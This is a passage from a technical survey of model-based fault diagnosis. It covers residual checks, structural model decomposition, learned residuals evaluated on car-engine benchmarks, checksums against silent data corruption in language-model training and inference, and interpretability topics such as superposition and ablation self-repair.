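An engineer can also decide case by case whether a passed check exonerates a part. Cordier and colleagues allow three entries in the signature table: 0 if a fault cannot disturb a check, 1 if it must, and X if it may. A passed check then clears a part marked 1 but not a part marked X. They prove that signature matching and hitting sets give the same diagnoses whenever both rest on the same assumptions, and they analyse those assumptions more fully in *Conflicts versus Analytical Redundancy Relations* (2004). Travé-Massuyès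 and Escobet illustrate the effect of exoneration with a model of three connected tanks and three checks. When only the third check fails, the diagnosis is a leak in the first tank if the passed checks are used to clear parts. Otherwise, the cause could also be a blockage in either of the two pipes between the tanks.

Exoneration is often a reasonable assumption. If each part of the A–B machine fails independently one time in a thousand, a fault in sensor 1 alone is about 500 times as likely as {A, B} and {A, sensor 2} combined. The pairs are even less likely than this suggests, because their two errors would also have to cancel exactly. The assumption is less reliable when faults have a common cause or when one fault causes another. Reiter's logic can express the second case with a rule that if one component is abnormal, another is too.

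Signature matching also takes little computation while the machine is running, because engineers work out the checks and signatures in advance and the on-board computer only has to evaluate the residuals and compare patterns. But a table covering every combination of *m* faults needs 2^*m* − 1 columns, so most tables list only single faults. Travé-Massuyès and Escobet describe hybrids that prepare the checks in advance and then apply the logical method to those that fail.

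### Cutting the model at a measured signal

The methods described so far give one computer all the readings and equations, which becomes slow for a large machine. In *A Structural Model Decomposition Framework for Systems Health Management*, Roychoudhury, Daigle and colleagues divide the model beforehand into smaller ones that can run separately. They cut the model at measured signals, because a smaller model can take the reading as an input instead of computing everything upstream of it.

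The residual *r*₂ is an example. It compares sensor 2's reading with a prediction based on sensor 1's reading, so B's input does not have to be calculated from *u*. A separate computer could therefore monitor B without a model of A, using only B's equation and the two readings. If a fault in A raises its output to 12, sensor 1 reads 12 and the predicted reading for sensor 2 becomes 15. B's actual output also becomes 15, so *r*₂ stays at zero and the fault in A does not set off B's check.

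Roychoudhury and colleagues demonstrate the method on three tanks in a row, with a pipe between neighbours and an outlet on each tank. Liquid flows into the first tank. The pressure *p*₁ at the bottom of that tank changes at the rate

(1/*K*₁) × (*Q*in − *p*₁/*R*₁ − (*p*₁ − *p*₂)/*R*₁₂)

where *Q*in is the inflow, *K*₁ is the amount of liquid that raises the pressure by one unit, and *R*₁ and *R*₁₂ are the flow resistances of the outlet and the connecting pipe. The rest of the machine affects tank 1 only through *p*₂, the pressure in tank 2. That pressure depends in turn on tank 3, so without further readings a computer has to simulate all three tanks together. With a level gauge in tank 2 it can calculate *p*₂ from the reading and simulate tank 1 alone.

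An algorithm finds these cuts by working backwards. It starts from the reading that a submodel should predict and picks an equation that gives this reading. It then looks for equations that give the unknowns in that equation, stopping wherever it reaches a known input or a usable measurement. With a level gauge in each tank, the algorithm produces three submodels of one tank each. They overlap slightly because the gauge reading that one submodel predicts is an input to its neighbour.

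The available sensors determine where the model can be cut. Roychoudhury and colleagues also try a version with one level gauge, in tank 1, and two flow meters, one in the first connecting pipe and one on the outlet of tank 3. The submodel for that outlet then has to cover tanks 2 and 3 together, since no single sensor gives the pressure in tank 2. It is harder to cut a model used to forecast when a tank's pressure will fall too low, because there are no future readings to use as inputs. The three-tank model can then be cut only if valves hold the flows between the tanks at known values.

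If no sensor measures the signal at a boundary, one subsystem's monitor can send the next an estimate of it. Roychoudhury and colleagues mention such schemes as an alternative to their own, in which the local monitors do not need to communicate. In the A–B machine without sensor 1, A's monitor could send 2*u* as its estimate of *x*₁, and B's monitor would then compare sensor 2 with 2*u* + 3. The drawback is that this comparison is *r*₃, which a fault in A disturbs. B's check could use a reading from sensor 1 even when A was faulty, provided the sensor worked, but an estimate calculated from A's equation is sound only if A works.

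### Why isolation needs larger pieces

A submodel of one tank can detect a fault in or next to that tank, but often cannot isolate it. Roychoudhury and colleagues distinguish faults by whether a residual jumps or drifts, which direction it moves, and which residual moves first. A blocked outlet on tank 1 and a blocked pipe between tanks 1 and 2 both make the level in tank 1 drift above its prediction, so the monitor for tank 1 cannot distinguish them on its own.

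The monitor for tank 1 can distinguish a blocked connecting pipe from a blocked outlet if its submodel also predicts the level in tank 2. A blocked pipe makes that level fall below its prediction, while a blocked outlet on tank 1 makes it rise above. But the larger submodel also contains the faults of tank 2, and a blocked outlet there makes both levels rise too. The monitor can then distinguish the two blocked outlets only by which level departs from its prediction first, since that is the level in the tank with the blockage. The monitor for tank 2 similarly has to include the level in tank 3. The monitor for tank 3 can stay as it is, because its residual drifts when the outlet is blocked and jumps when the tank suddenly loses capacity.

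Roychoudhury and colleagues extend each submodel in this way, one sensor at a time, until its monitor can distinguish its own faults from all other faults in the machine. When a fault occurs, exactly one monitor identifies it, and the others can rule it out as one of theirs without exchanging any messages. In the worst case, the extension continues until every submodel includes every sensor, which means the isolation problem for that machine cannot be divided.

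Faults in the A–B machine also become harder to locate if separate computers monitor A and B. One computer evaluates *r*₁ and the other *r*₂, but neither evaluates *r*₃, which involves both A and B. With readings of 12 and 14, their combined results are consistent with a single fault in sensor 1, which *r*₃ would have ruled out.

### What division saves

In *An Efficient Model-based Diagnosis Engine for Hybrid Systems using Structural Model Decomposition*, Bregon, Narasimhan and colleagues measured the effect of these cuts on a NASA testbed. The testbed is a small electrical system in which a battery powers a fan and other loads through relays and circuit breakers. They ran the same diagnosis program on 66 recorded faults, first with the whole model and then with the model cut at its sensors. The program spends most of its time testing candidate explanations one after another.

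| | Whole model | Divided model |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates tested, sensor faults | 277 | 54 |
| Candidates tested, other faults | 44 | 20 |
| Diagnostic errors, all faults | 19 | 11 |

The search is shorter because it stops at the boundaries of a submodel. When one of the loads failed, the readings from two current sensors differed from the whole model's predictions, and the program treated all six components upstream of both sensors as possible causes. In the divided model, only the reading from the sensor nearest the load differed from its prediction, which left two possible causes, the load and the relay next to it. Both versions still reported the wrong part, because the program tried the relay first and a relay fault fitted the readings. Dividing the model did not prevent this error because there is no sensor between the relay and the load to distinguish their faults.

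Dividing the model shortened the search most for sensor faults. When the current sensor near the load was faulty, the program that used the whole model tried it last of seven possible components, because it rated sensor faults as less probable. In the divided model, predictions failed to match readings in two neighbouring submodels, one that predicts this sensor's reading and one that uses it as an input. The sensor was the only component they shared, so the program tried it first. Bregon and colleagues represent the sensor as one component that belongs to both submodels, because otherwise the two submodels would indicate separate faults.

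Dividing the model also reduced errors. In the whole model, small inaccuracies accumulate from one component to the next, while the divided model starts again from a measured value at each cut. However, each measured value brings its noise into the next submodel, which sometimes delays detection. In one test, the program identified a faulty current sensor with the whole model but not with the divided one. Bregon and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to sensors that are not too noisy, and they leave multiple faults for later work.

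### Tracing alarms across boundaries

B's check passes when A is faulty only because it predicts B's output from B's actual input. A monitor that only compared sensor 2's readings with their usual range would raise an alarm for B as soon as A went wrong. In a large plant, such alarms can spread far from the original fault. *Data-Driven Diagnosis for Large Cyber-Physical-Systems with Minimal Prior Information* (Steude, Diedrich and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hydraulic system in which a faulty pump causes abnormal pressure readings in the valves connected to it.

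Instead of equations for each subsystem, Steude and colleagues use a neural network, trained on records of normal operation, to flag subsystems whose signals look unusual. They trace the alarms back through a graph in which an arrow runs from one subsystem to another if a fault can spread that way. Any subsystem from which the arrows lead to an alarm is a candidate, even if it has raised no alarm itself. Each candidate's score depends on how many of the alarms it can reach, how close it is to them, whether it is abnormal itself, and the length of the unbroken chain of alarms that starts from it. The algorithm picks the candidates with the highest scores and repeats the process for any alarms they do not explain.

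Physical systems often contain loops, which make this tracing ambiguous. If a pump affects a valve, the valve affects a tank and the tank affects the pump, a fault in any one can spread to the other two, and the arrows alone do not show where it began. The diagnosis then depends on the other criteria in the score, and engineers must choose how much weight to give each one. Checking every possible set of subsystems would be more thorough, but the number of sets doubles with each added subsystem, so Steude and colleagues accept that their algorithm can miss explanations.

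In experiments with simulated data, the algorithm's answer included the true source in 82% of cases and narrowed the search in 73%. Both figures matter because an answer that listed every subsystem would always include the true source without narrowing the search.

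## Learned checks on a known structure

Engineers often know which quantities in a machine influence one another but not the formulas that connect them. For example, the flow out of a tank depends on the level of the liquid, but the exact relation varies with the shape and condition of the outlet. A neural network can learn such relations from recorded measurements. Here the monitored system is a physical machine, and the neural network is used to check it.

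Training a network to recognise faults from examples requires recordings of each fault, which are scarce. In *The DX Competition 2025 and Its Benchmarks*, Pill, Jung and colleagues (2025) give the example of a German test rocket engine. Nobody can record faults on it deliberately because the engine might fail catastrophically. A residual requires only a description of healthy behaviour, and recordings of healthy behaviour are much easier to get.

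### Wiring a network to an MSO set

*Isolation and Localization of Unknown Faults Using Neural Network-Based Residuals* (Jung, 2019) simulates two tanks. A known flow enters tank 1, which drains into tank 2. Each tank has a level gauge and a flow meter on its outlet. The structural model has eight equations, one for each tank's level, each outlet and each sensor. In the outlet equations, the flow is an unspecified function of the tank's level.

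Jung starts from the MSO sets, the smallest groups of equations that contain a check. One of them consists of the equations for tank 1, its outlet and its flow meter. The flow meter's equation serves for the comparison, and the other two give the order of calculation. The level follows from the previous level and the inflow, and the outflow follows from the level. In place of each missing formula Jung puts a small neural network, *N*₁ or *N*₂:

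level estimate = *N*₁(previous level estimate, previous inflow)

residual = flow meter reading − *N*₂(level estimate)

This network is *recurrent*, meaning that it carries a value, here the level estimate, forward from one moment to the next. Training adjusts both parts to minimize the squared residuals on data without faults. The weights then stay fixed.

Restricting the inputs makes it possible to isolate faults. A network that received all the readings might predict the flow more accurately, but a fault in any sensor could then disturb its prediction. One check predicts the level in tank 1 from the inflow and the measured outflow, so the condition of the outlet should not affect it. Its network calculates only the change in level, and the program adds this to the previous estimate. If the network also received the estimated level, it could learn to infer the outflow from that level, and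 a blocked outlet would then disturb the check.

Jung built seven residuals in this way:

| Residual | Predicts | From | Parts covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| *r*₁ | flow meter 2 | level gauge 2 | outlet 2, gauge 2, meter 2 |
| *r*₂ | flow meter 1 | level gauge 1 | outlet 1, gauge 1, meter 1 |
| *r*₃ | flow meter 2 | flow meter 1 | tank 2, outlet 2, both meters |
| *r*₄ | level gauge 2 | level gauge 1 | tank 2, both outlets, both gauges |
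| *r*₅ | flow meter 1 | inflow | tank 1, outlet 1, meter 1 |
| *r*₆ | level gauge 1 | inflow, flow meter 1 | tank 1, gauge 1, meter 1 |
| *r*₇ | level gauge 2 | inflow | both tanks, both outlets, gauge 2 |

When Jung simulated a leak in tank 1, *r*₅ and *r*₆ changed clearly. The only parts both cover are tank 1 and flow meter 1, so a single fault must be in one of these. *r*₇ also covers tank 1 and should have reacted, but its prediction was probably too inaccurate to reveal the leak. If it had reacted, only tank 1 would have remained as a candidate, because *r*₇ does not use flow meter 1. Treating a passed check as proof of health would have wrongly ruled out tank 1.

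A blockage in the outlet of tank 2 disturbed residuals *r*₁ and *r*₄, which left that outlet and level gauge 2 as possible causes. Residual *r*₃ jumped when the blockage began but soon returned to normal. An alarm sensitive enough to detect the jump would have identified the outlet as the cause.

In both cases the list of suspected parts was short and included the right one, although the networks had never been trained on examples of a leak or a blockage. But these were only two simulated faults, and Jung compared the residuals before and after each fault instead of testing an automatic alarm.

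### The method on a real engine

*Residual Generation Using Physically-Based Grey-Box Recurrent Neural Networks For Engine Fault Diagnosis* (Jung, 2020) applies the method to a car engine on a test bench. The structural model describes the air's path through the engine with 94 equations. The exhaust gas drives a turbine, which drives the compressor at the intake, so a disturbance in one place soon affects the rest.

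The model contains 144 MSO sets, but only 17 of them allow every changing quantity to be calculated by integration, without differentiating noisy signals. From these, Jung used only the checks that predict the air flow through the filter, the pressure after the intercooler (which cools the compressed air), or the pressure in the intake manifold (which distributes air to the cylinders). The others predict readings such as temperatures, which varied too little in the training data for a network to learn from them. The checks Jung kept share most of their equations. With so few sensors, a check has to cover a large part of the engine to have more equations than unknowns, even when the formulas are learned.

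The training data came from a healthy engine following a standard half-hour driving cycle. For the tests, Jung introduced leaks and scaled individual sensor readings up or down by as much as 20%. Each network was best at detecting faults in the sensor whose reading it predicted. Three of the networks hardly reacted to air-flow sensor faults of any size.

To catch small but lasting deviations, Jung adds up each residual over time:

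new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + residual − allowance)

The allowance keeps the total near zero while the residual contains only noise. A small constant shift that exceeds the allowance makes the total grow until it crosses a threshold. A second total does the same for negative shifts. This method can detect some faults that are barely visible in individual samples, but it raises the alarm later.

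Jung also plotted four residuals together to see whether the faults formed separate groups. All the faults were distinct from healthy operation and most from one another, but a leak in the intake manifold overlapped with a fault in the manifold's pressure sensor. Jung gives no overall figure for how often the method isolates the right fault.

Jung trained eight copies of a network from different random starting weights and used the spread of their predictions to estimate uncertainty. The spread grew when the engine was speeding up or slowing down. Mohammadi and colleagues use this kind of estimate to set the alarm threshold. This helps with ordinary noise, but networks trained on the same recordings can agree and still be wrong in a situation the recordings don't contain. Jung warns that a residual may come from either a fault or a healthy engine running in an unfamiliar way.

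### Six attempts at the same engine

The engine was used in a public competition, LiU-ICE, named after Linköping University and the internal combustion engine. *A fault diagnosis benchmark of technical systems with incomplete data* (Jung, Frisk and colleagues, 2025) compares the six entries from 2024. Participants received one healthy recording, seven recordings with faults, and the 94 equations without their parameter values. The organisers then tested the entries on fault sizes that were not in the training data.

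Anna Sztyber-Betley of the Warsaw University of Technology first tried the approach that structural analysis suggests. She trained networks on healthy data and looked up the pattern of failed checks in the theoretical fault signatures. This failed because several MSO sets used the same sensors but had different theoretical signatures. Checks built from formulas can still differ in this case, because each residual uses its own equations. An ordinary network learns only a relation between its inputs and its output, so two MSO sets with the same sensors produce the same network, and it is unclear which signature applies. A second method of structural analysis produced checks that were all sensitive to every fault, which she attributes to the engine's feedback loops.

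Jung's recurrent networks preserve more of the order of calculation, but they are trained only to predict accurately. The 2020 study leaves it to future work to ensure that a trained network ignores the faults it should ignore.

Sztyber-Betley's final entry kept the learned residuals but interpreted them with a classifier trained on recordings of faults. It ranked the correct fault highest in 50.1% of the samples in which it had detected a fault. In the training data, the manifold pressure sensor's faults were all readings that were too low. The entry isolated new faults of this kind well but did poorly when the sensor read too high. The results also varied considerably when she repeated the training with different starting weights.

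A team at the University of Bergamo, which used no neural networks, achieved the best fault isolation. The team wrote four short regression formulas, choosing the variables mainly from published engine equations, and a computer continually re-estimated the coefficients while the engine ran. A change in certain coefficients indicated a fault, and the team used the recordings to find out which coefficients react to which faults. Its entry raised no false alarms, detected 83.1% of faulty samples and ranked the correct fault highest in 85.5% of those.

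An entry that combined neural networks with fuzzy rules had a higher detection rate, 97.2%, but an isolation rate of only 68.0%. The three weakest entries gave false alarms in 42% to 70% of healthy samples. Jung and colleagues think differences in air pressure and temperature between recordings were the likely cause, since these affect how a healthy engine behaves.

### The winning entry of 2025

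Participants in the 2025 competition received many more recordings of faults, and the final test used a different driving cycle. *Data-Driven Fault Detection and Isolation Enhanced with System Structural Relationships* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning entry. The winning team had two healthy recordings and 23 with a fault that began about two minutes into the cycle. These 23 covered seven sizes of fault for each of three sensors, and two sizes of leak.

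Their program works in four stages:

- An *autoencoder*, a network that compresses the readings into a few numbers and tries to reconstruct them, watches for anything unusual. It has learned only from healthy data, so it should reconstruct faulty data badly.
- A persistence filter waits until the autoencoder has flagged 80% of the samples in the last seven seconds. It then declares a fault and keeps the alarm on for the rest of the drive.
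- Four small networks, each based on an MSO set, predict one reading from others and calculate the prediction errors.
- A classifier converts the four errors into a probability for each of the four known faults. It has learned from recordings of those faults.

The engine's structure is therefore used only to isolate faults, not to detect them. In theory, the four checks are enough to tell all the faults apart without a classifier. A leak, for instance, should disturb only two of the four. In practice, noise and limited data made this unreliable, so Coursey and colleagues replaced the signature table with the classifier.

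| | Provided data | New driving cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty samples detected | 87% | 100% |
| False alarms in healthy samples | 0% | 52.6% |
| Average probability given to the correct fault | 73.8% | 66.2% |

The rates are calculated per sample, not per fault. On the provided data, the program eventually detected all 23 faults, but it detected the smaller leak only in the last 14% of the time the leak was present. The 73.8% figure is also too favorable, because the classifier was trained on the same recordings of faults. Coursey and colleagues had also used 16 of those recordings to tune the detector.

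The new cycle consisted of city driving, and the autoencoder treated much of it as abnormal. On a healthy engine, the alarm was on 91.3% of the time. The persistence filter, which had suppressed false alarms on the old cycle, made them worse here because a single seven-second stretch flagged as abnormal set off an alarm that never ended. This also explains much of the perfect detection rate, since every faulty sample counts as detected if the alarm is already on when the fault begins.

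The competition's score is the average of the detection rate, the probability assigned to the correct fault, and 100% minus the false-alarm rate. The winning entry scored 71.2 and the runner-up 60.5. The winner's isolation stage would still have scored 55.4 with an alarm that was always on.

The change of driving cycle affected isolation less. For the three sensor faults, the average probability fell from 77.6% on the provided data to 66.2% on the final test, which contained no leaks. Relations between readings may carry over to new driving conditions better than the overall pattern of the readings does. But Coursey and colleagues did not test a version without the structure-based networks, so their results do not show how much the structure contributed. The 66.2% is also not directly comparable with the Bergamo team's 85.5%, which measures how often the correct fault ranked highest and comes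 from the old driving cycle.

### Wrong readings and changed machines

Leaks were the hardest faults for the winning entry to isolate. On the provided data for the smaller leak, it assigned a probability of 33.6% to the leak and 33.7% to a fault in the air-flow sensor. For the larger leak, the figures were 34.7% and 31.0%. A mechanic would need to know whether the fault was in the engine or the sensor, because a leak changes the engine itself, while a sensor fault may change only what the computer reads.

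In a simple machine, sensor faults and component faults affect the readings differently. If sensor 1 in the earlier A–B machine reads too high, only that reading changes, but if component A produces too much, the error passes through B and both readings change. The rocket engine described by Pill and colleagues behaves similarly in simulation, because its valves follow preset commands regardless of the sensor readings. A sensor fault alters only that sensor's signal and the values calculated from it, while a leak or a stuck valve affects the whole engine.

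A car engine is harder to diagnose because its control unit acts on the sensor readings. The organisers introduced the sensor faults inside the control unit, so a false pressure reading could change how the unit ran the engine. This could change the real pressures and flows, which other sensors would then measure correctly.

Distinguishing a leak from an air-flow sensor fault requires a check that responds to the leak but not to the sensor fault. One of the Bergamo team's formulas reacted to both faults. Another, which relates engine speed to manifold pressure without using the air-flow reading, reacted only to leaks, so the team could use the two formulas together to tell the faults apart.

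### What engineers still have to supply

Learning replaces the formulas and their parameters, but people who know the machine still have to list the variables, state which ones directly influence each other, and mark where each fault would enter. They also have to choose the sensors and the checks. For a tank or an engine, this knowledge comes from physics and the design drawings, but a trained neural network doesn't come with a comparable list of equations.

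The method of Steude and colleagues traces alarms from one subsystem to another. It does not require anyone to specify which variables appear in which equation, but it can only narrow a fault down to a subsystem.

Even a good structural model covers only the parts its builders thought to include. Suppose both level gauges in the two-tank system share a power supply that weakens, making both read low. The fault should disturb *r*₁ and *r*₂, which have no part in common, so no single fault in the model can explain the readings. The hitting-set method would list the two gauges among its possible pairs, as if they had failed separately, but it could not identify the power supply because the model does not contain one.

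A classifier can choose only among the faults in its training data unless it has some way of rejecting them all. Coursey and colleagues' program returns "unknown" when no fault reaches a probability of 35%, and otherwise reports the most likely fault with complete confidence. All the faults in their data were of known types, so they could not test whether the program would recognise a new type as unknown. It would misidentify a new fault if the prediction errors were similar to those of a known one.

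New operating conditions can cause false alarms even if the model includes every part. The formula for the heater in the earlier example, *T* + 20*u*, applies on a freezing night as well as on a mild day. A network trained only on mild days may be far off in the cold, and its prediction error would look like a fault. More varied training data reduces the problem, but only for the recorded conditions.

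Coursey and colleagues suggest that the detector keep learning during use, from data assumed to be healthy. It could then adapt to changes in weather and driving style. But it could also adapt to a sensor that drifts slowly enough to pass as healthy, and so learn to treat the fault as normal.

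## Why a trained neural network lacks a model of this kind

A trained neural network lacks the kind of model that the methods for truck engines rely on, so those methods may not work on it directly. This is true even though its developer, unlike the competitors in the engine benchmark, knows every parameter value as well as every equation and can record any activation without installing a sensor.

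A network with two units is enough to test this idea. It should give a positive output when its inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂ add up to more than 10, and a negative output when they add up to less. Suppose *x*₂ was close to zero in all the training examples. Training could then produce a network that ignores *x*₂:

*h* = max(0, *x*₁)

*y* = *h* − 10

The inputs 4 and 9 add up to 13, so the output should be positive. The network calculates *h* = 4 and *y* = −6, so its output has the wrong sign. But both equations hold, so the residuals *h* − max(0, *x*₁) and *y* − (*h* − 10) are zero.

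Suppose a bit flips in memory and the computer stores *h* as 20 instead of 4. The first residual becomes 16. The second stays at zero, because *y* is now 10, as it should be if *h* is 20. The residuals therefore detect the fault and isolate it to the first unit. But the output is now positive, which happens to be correct, so the fault triggers an alarm for a correct output, when there was none for the incorrect output before the bit flipped.

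The equations thus expose execution faults but not functional failures, because they describe what the network does, whereas a nominal model has to describe what it should do. Using the weights as a nominal model is like using the heater's look-up table from the winter when half the element had already failed. A car's air-flow table also comes from data, but engineers can check it against measurements of the real air flow. For *h* there is nothing to measure, and the training examples give only the right output of the whole network for certain inputs, not the right value of *h*.

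### Checksums for matrix products

Execution faults are themselves worth catching. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites a report from Meta of six unplanned interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3, all caused by hardware that returned wrong results without an error message. Google estimated that one such event occurred every week or two while it trained Gemini.

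Repeating every calculation would double the cost. Most of the work in a large network consists of multiplying matrices, however, and a checksum can test a matrix product much more cheaply. Suppose a layer has the weights

W = [[1, 2], [3, 4]]

and the input *x* = (1, 1). Its outputs are 1 + 2 = 3 and 3 + 4 = 7, which add up to 10. We can get the same total by adding up the columns of W first, which gives 4 and 6, and multiplying these by the input: 4 × 1 + 6 × 1 = 10. If the chip returns 5 instead of 7, the outputs add up to 8 and the residual is −2.

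This residual does not show which output is wrong. *V-ABFT* (Gao, Hua and Chen, 2026) describes how to find it with a second checksum, which counts the first output once, the second twice and so on. The correct total is 3 + 2 × 7 = 17, but the faulty outputs give 3 + 2 × 5 = 13, a residual of −4. Dividing −4 by the first residual, −2, gives 2, so the second output is wrong, and adding 2 to it restores the 7. The method assumes a single error. In a layer with three outputs, errors of +1 in the first and third would give residuals of 2 and 4, and dividing 4 by 2 would wrongly identify the second output as faulty.

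The two ways of reaching the total round differently, so the residual is not zero even on healthy hardware. The classical formula for the threshold holds only if the number of products in each sum, multiplied by the relative rounding error, is at most 0.01. For sums of 4,096 products, this figure is 0.0005 in a 32-bit format but about 32 in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that many networks use and that has only seven bits for the mantissa (a number's digits). When Ma and colleagues used the formula in bfloat16, the check raised false alarms on healthy machines.

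*Calibrating the Checksum* (Khosla, 2026) measured about 80 million residuals on healthy hardware and derived a threshold that should give one false alarm per million matrix products. With that threshold, the checksum caught 304 of 400 single-bit flips in the exponent (76%), short of the 90% target set before the experiment. It caught none of 600 errors in the lowest three bits of the mantissa. The experiment used random matrices, one type of chip and artificial errors.

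Missing the smallest errors may not matter much, because they rarely change an answer. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) flipped individual bits in a small Microsoft model that used another 16-bit format. Flipping the top exponent bit reduced the model's accuracy on yes-or-no questions from 84% to 63%, while most other flips had much less effect.

### Checking whole language models

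Running such checks throughout a large model takes time. In *Revisiting Cauchy-Schwarz Norm Bounds for SDC Detection in LLM Inference*, Altenbernd, Everingham and colleagues (2026) flipped between one and 256 bits at a time in experiments with four models of seven or eight billion weights. Most of the faults did not change the generated text. The checksums raised no false alarms in runs without faults, but they slowed the models by 6% to 13% in separate timing tests.

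Altenbernd and colleagues also tried a test that needs less computation and checks only that no output is impossibly large. An output cannot exceed the length of its row of weights multiplied by the length of the input, where length means the square root of the sum of squares. In the example above, the limit for the second output is 5 × √2, or about 7.07. The test would catch an error that changed the 7 to 23, but would miss one that changed it to 5. The room alarm set at 15 degrees also checks a limit, but here the limit changes with the input. In ordinary models, the test kept 99% of the checksum's ability to detect faults and added less than 5% to the running time. Altenbernd and colleagues suspect that the checksum's own thresholds were loose, which would explain why the simpler test did almost as well.

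The low-compute test did worse in a mixture-of-experts model, where a small router sends each token to a few of several subnetworks. The test had only 55% of the checksum's detection ability when applied to the router. A small error in the router can send a token to the wrong subnetwork.

Engineers can also save time by checking only some of the layers. Huang and colleagues propose checksums for layers that output no more values than they receive, because fewer correct values dilute an error there. Covering just under a third of the matrix arithmetic this way prevented 80% to 90% of the accuracy loss from injected faults.

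Faulty hardware in real data centres has been harder to detect. Ma and colleagues obtained 15 machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn for silent errors, and trained a model on them with checksums in a 32-bit format. The checksums raised frequent alarms on only one machine. In an earlier bfloat16 comparison with a healthy machine, 12 of the 15 had produced wrong results, but the one that later set off the checksums had produced very few. The undetected errors may have been too small to exceed the threshold, or may have arisen outside the matrix products. The checksums also slowed the chips, which may have made errors rarer.

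A simpler test is to run one step twice and compare the results. Huang and colleagues did this with the first token of a model's answer. The test caught 82% of the injected faults that reduced accuracy, and increased the wait for the first token by 3.4%.

### One output or every activation

Structural analysis shows which execution faults a network's equations can isolate. In a fully connected network, every unit feeds every unit in the next layer. Suppose we know the inputs and observe a single output, but none of the hidden activations. Each of the *n* units contributes one equation and one unknown, and the output reading adds one more equation, giving *n* + 1 equations for *n* unknowns. Every unit influences the output, so the check needs all *n* + 1 equations, which makes the entire network one MSO set.

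The only possible residual is the difference between the output and a recalculation from the inputs. After the bit flip in the two-unit network, this residual is 10 − (−6) = 16. The fault could be in the first unit, in the second or in the reading of the output. A larger network has more possible fault locations, and they all have the same signature.

With a second output, structural analysis would classify every hidden unit as isolable, because an error in each unit shifts the two outputs in a different proportion. This is again a best case, because a network with ten thousand hidden units has ten thousand such proportions, many nearly equal, and rounding would make the nearly equal ones impossible to tell apart.

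Recording all the activations removes the difficulty, and provides more measurements than the sensors on any engine. Each unit can then be checked separately, as component B could with sensors on both sides, so a developer could trace an execution fault to a single unit. For the inputs 4 and 9, though, every check passes, because each one tests only whether a unit's output matches its own arithmetic.

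### Units that share their work

Studying the units of a trained network one by one may not supply the missing descriptions of what each ought to do, because a unit often has no definite job, unlike a valve or a pump in an engine. One reason is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features of its input than it has units by giving each feature a pattern across several units. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) demonstrates the effect in small networks.

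Two units can represent three features of a text like this:

| Feature | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| In French | 1 | 0 |
| Contains code | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Is a poem | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To read a feature, a later layer multiplies each of the two activations by the matching number in the feature's pattern, adds the results and treats a negative sum as zero. A French news report sets the units to 1 and 0. The reading for French is then 1, and the other two readings are −0.5, which count as zero. A French poem sets the units to 0.5 and −0.87, the sum of the patterns for its two features, and both features then read 0.5 instead of 1. This error matters little if French poems are rare.

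An activation of −0.5 in unit 1 is normal for a text with code and also for a poem, so one feature is not enough to specify the unit's correct value. Damage is equally hard to interpret, because a fault in one unit can cause several symptoms of different strength. If unit 1 is stuck at zero, the network no longer recognises French at all, while its readings for code and poetry fall from 1 to about 0.75.

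Larger parts might have clearer functions, and several methods try to extract them from trained networks. Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, note that it is unclear whether layers or attention heads (small units that fetch information from earlier tokens) are meaningful parts. They propose a test for networks that sort inputs into classes. To pass, the extracted parts must differ from one another, each must be smaller than the network, and together they must make the same decisions as the network on inputs near a *decision boundary*, where a slight change to the input alters the class the network assigns.

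Two networks can score equally well on ordinary test data and still have different boundaries, so agreement on that data is not enough. For example, if *x*₂ is close to zero throughout the test data, the rules *x*₁ > 10 and *x*₁ + *x*₂ > 10 give almost the same results. Lee and colleagues found that language models largely passed their test, while vision models often failed it.

If a network passes, engineers can study its parts separately, which helps diagnosis. The network still has no nominal model, because the standard of comparison is the original network. A faithful division of the two-unit network must therefore return −6 for the inputs 4 and 9, as the original does.

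### Strong influences between parts

Parts of a neural network affect one another much more widely than neighbouring tanks do. In a *transformer*, the design behind most language models, each block of layers adds its result to a running total that all later blocks use.

Transformers also rescale their activations repeatedly to keep them in a convenient range, often by dividing each value by the root mean square of its group. Four activations of 1 have a root mean square of 1, so dividing leaves them unchanged. If a fault turns one of them into 100, the root mean square rises to about 50, and the three healthy values shrink to 0.02. A monitor that checked each value only against its usual range would report all four. The kettle that lowers the heater's voltage has a similar effect. Khosla notes earlier work in which the components just before such a step were much more sensitive to errors.

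Influence also extends over time. Language models store intermediate results for each token and reuse them for every later token. Altenbernd and colleagues found that a fault could enter this store and alter the text several steps later. When they switched the store off and had the model recalculate everything, fewer faults changed the text. Huang and colleagues found that the damage varied sharply between neighbouring layers. Faults in the stored values of layer 8 left accuracy on science questions at 82.5%, but faults in layer 9 reduced it to 73.3%.

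For execution faults, a developer can cut these connections at the recorded activations. Ma and colleagues ran each faulty machine alongside a healthy one and compared their results after each attention or feed-forward module. They then replaced the faulty result with the healthy one, so that the next module started from correct inputs. This is the same kind of cut as the one at a level gauge between two tanks, and it shows exactly which modules produced errors. The method does not work for a functional failure, because every healthy machine computes the same unwanted values.

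### Damage that later layers hide

Researchers often investigate a part of a network by removing it, usually by setting its activations to zero or to their average, and observing what changes. This is called *ablation*. Often the output does not visibly change, even when the part matters.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) traces the evidence to a study of how a small language model completes sentences with the right name. When the researchers removed the attention heads that supplied the name, backup heads partly replaced them, and other heads that normally worked against the name became weaker. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found that layers of the larger model Chinchilla 7B also compensate for one another, which they named the *Hydra effect*. Rushing and Nanda later attributed part of this self-repair to the rescaling step. Removing a part makes the running total smaller, and rescaling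 then enlarges what is left.

In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), researchers took a model with 410 million weights and removed, one after another, ten heads that retrieve information from earlier text. As more heads were removed, the backup heads responded more strongly, and heads that hold back the copying of earlier words almost stopped doing so. Both changes helped to restore the answer. The researchers then left the retrieval heads in place and blocked only their direct input to selected backup heads. The backup heads did not compensate, so their response must also depend on other routes through the network.

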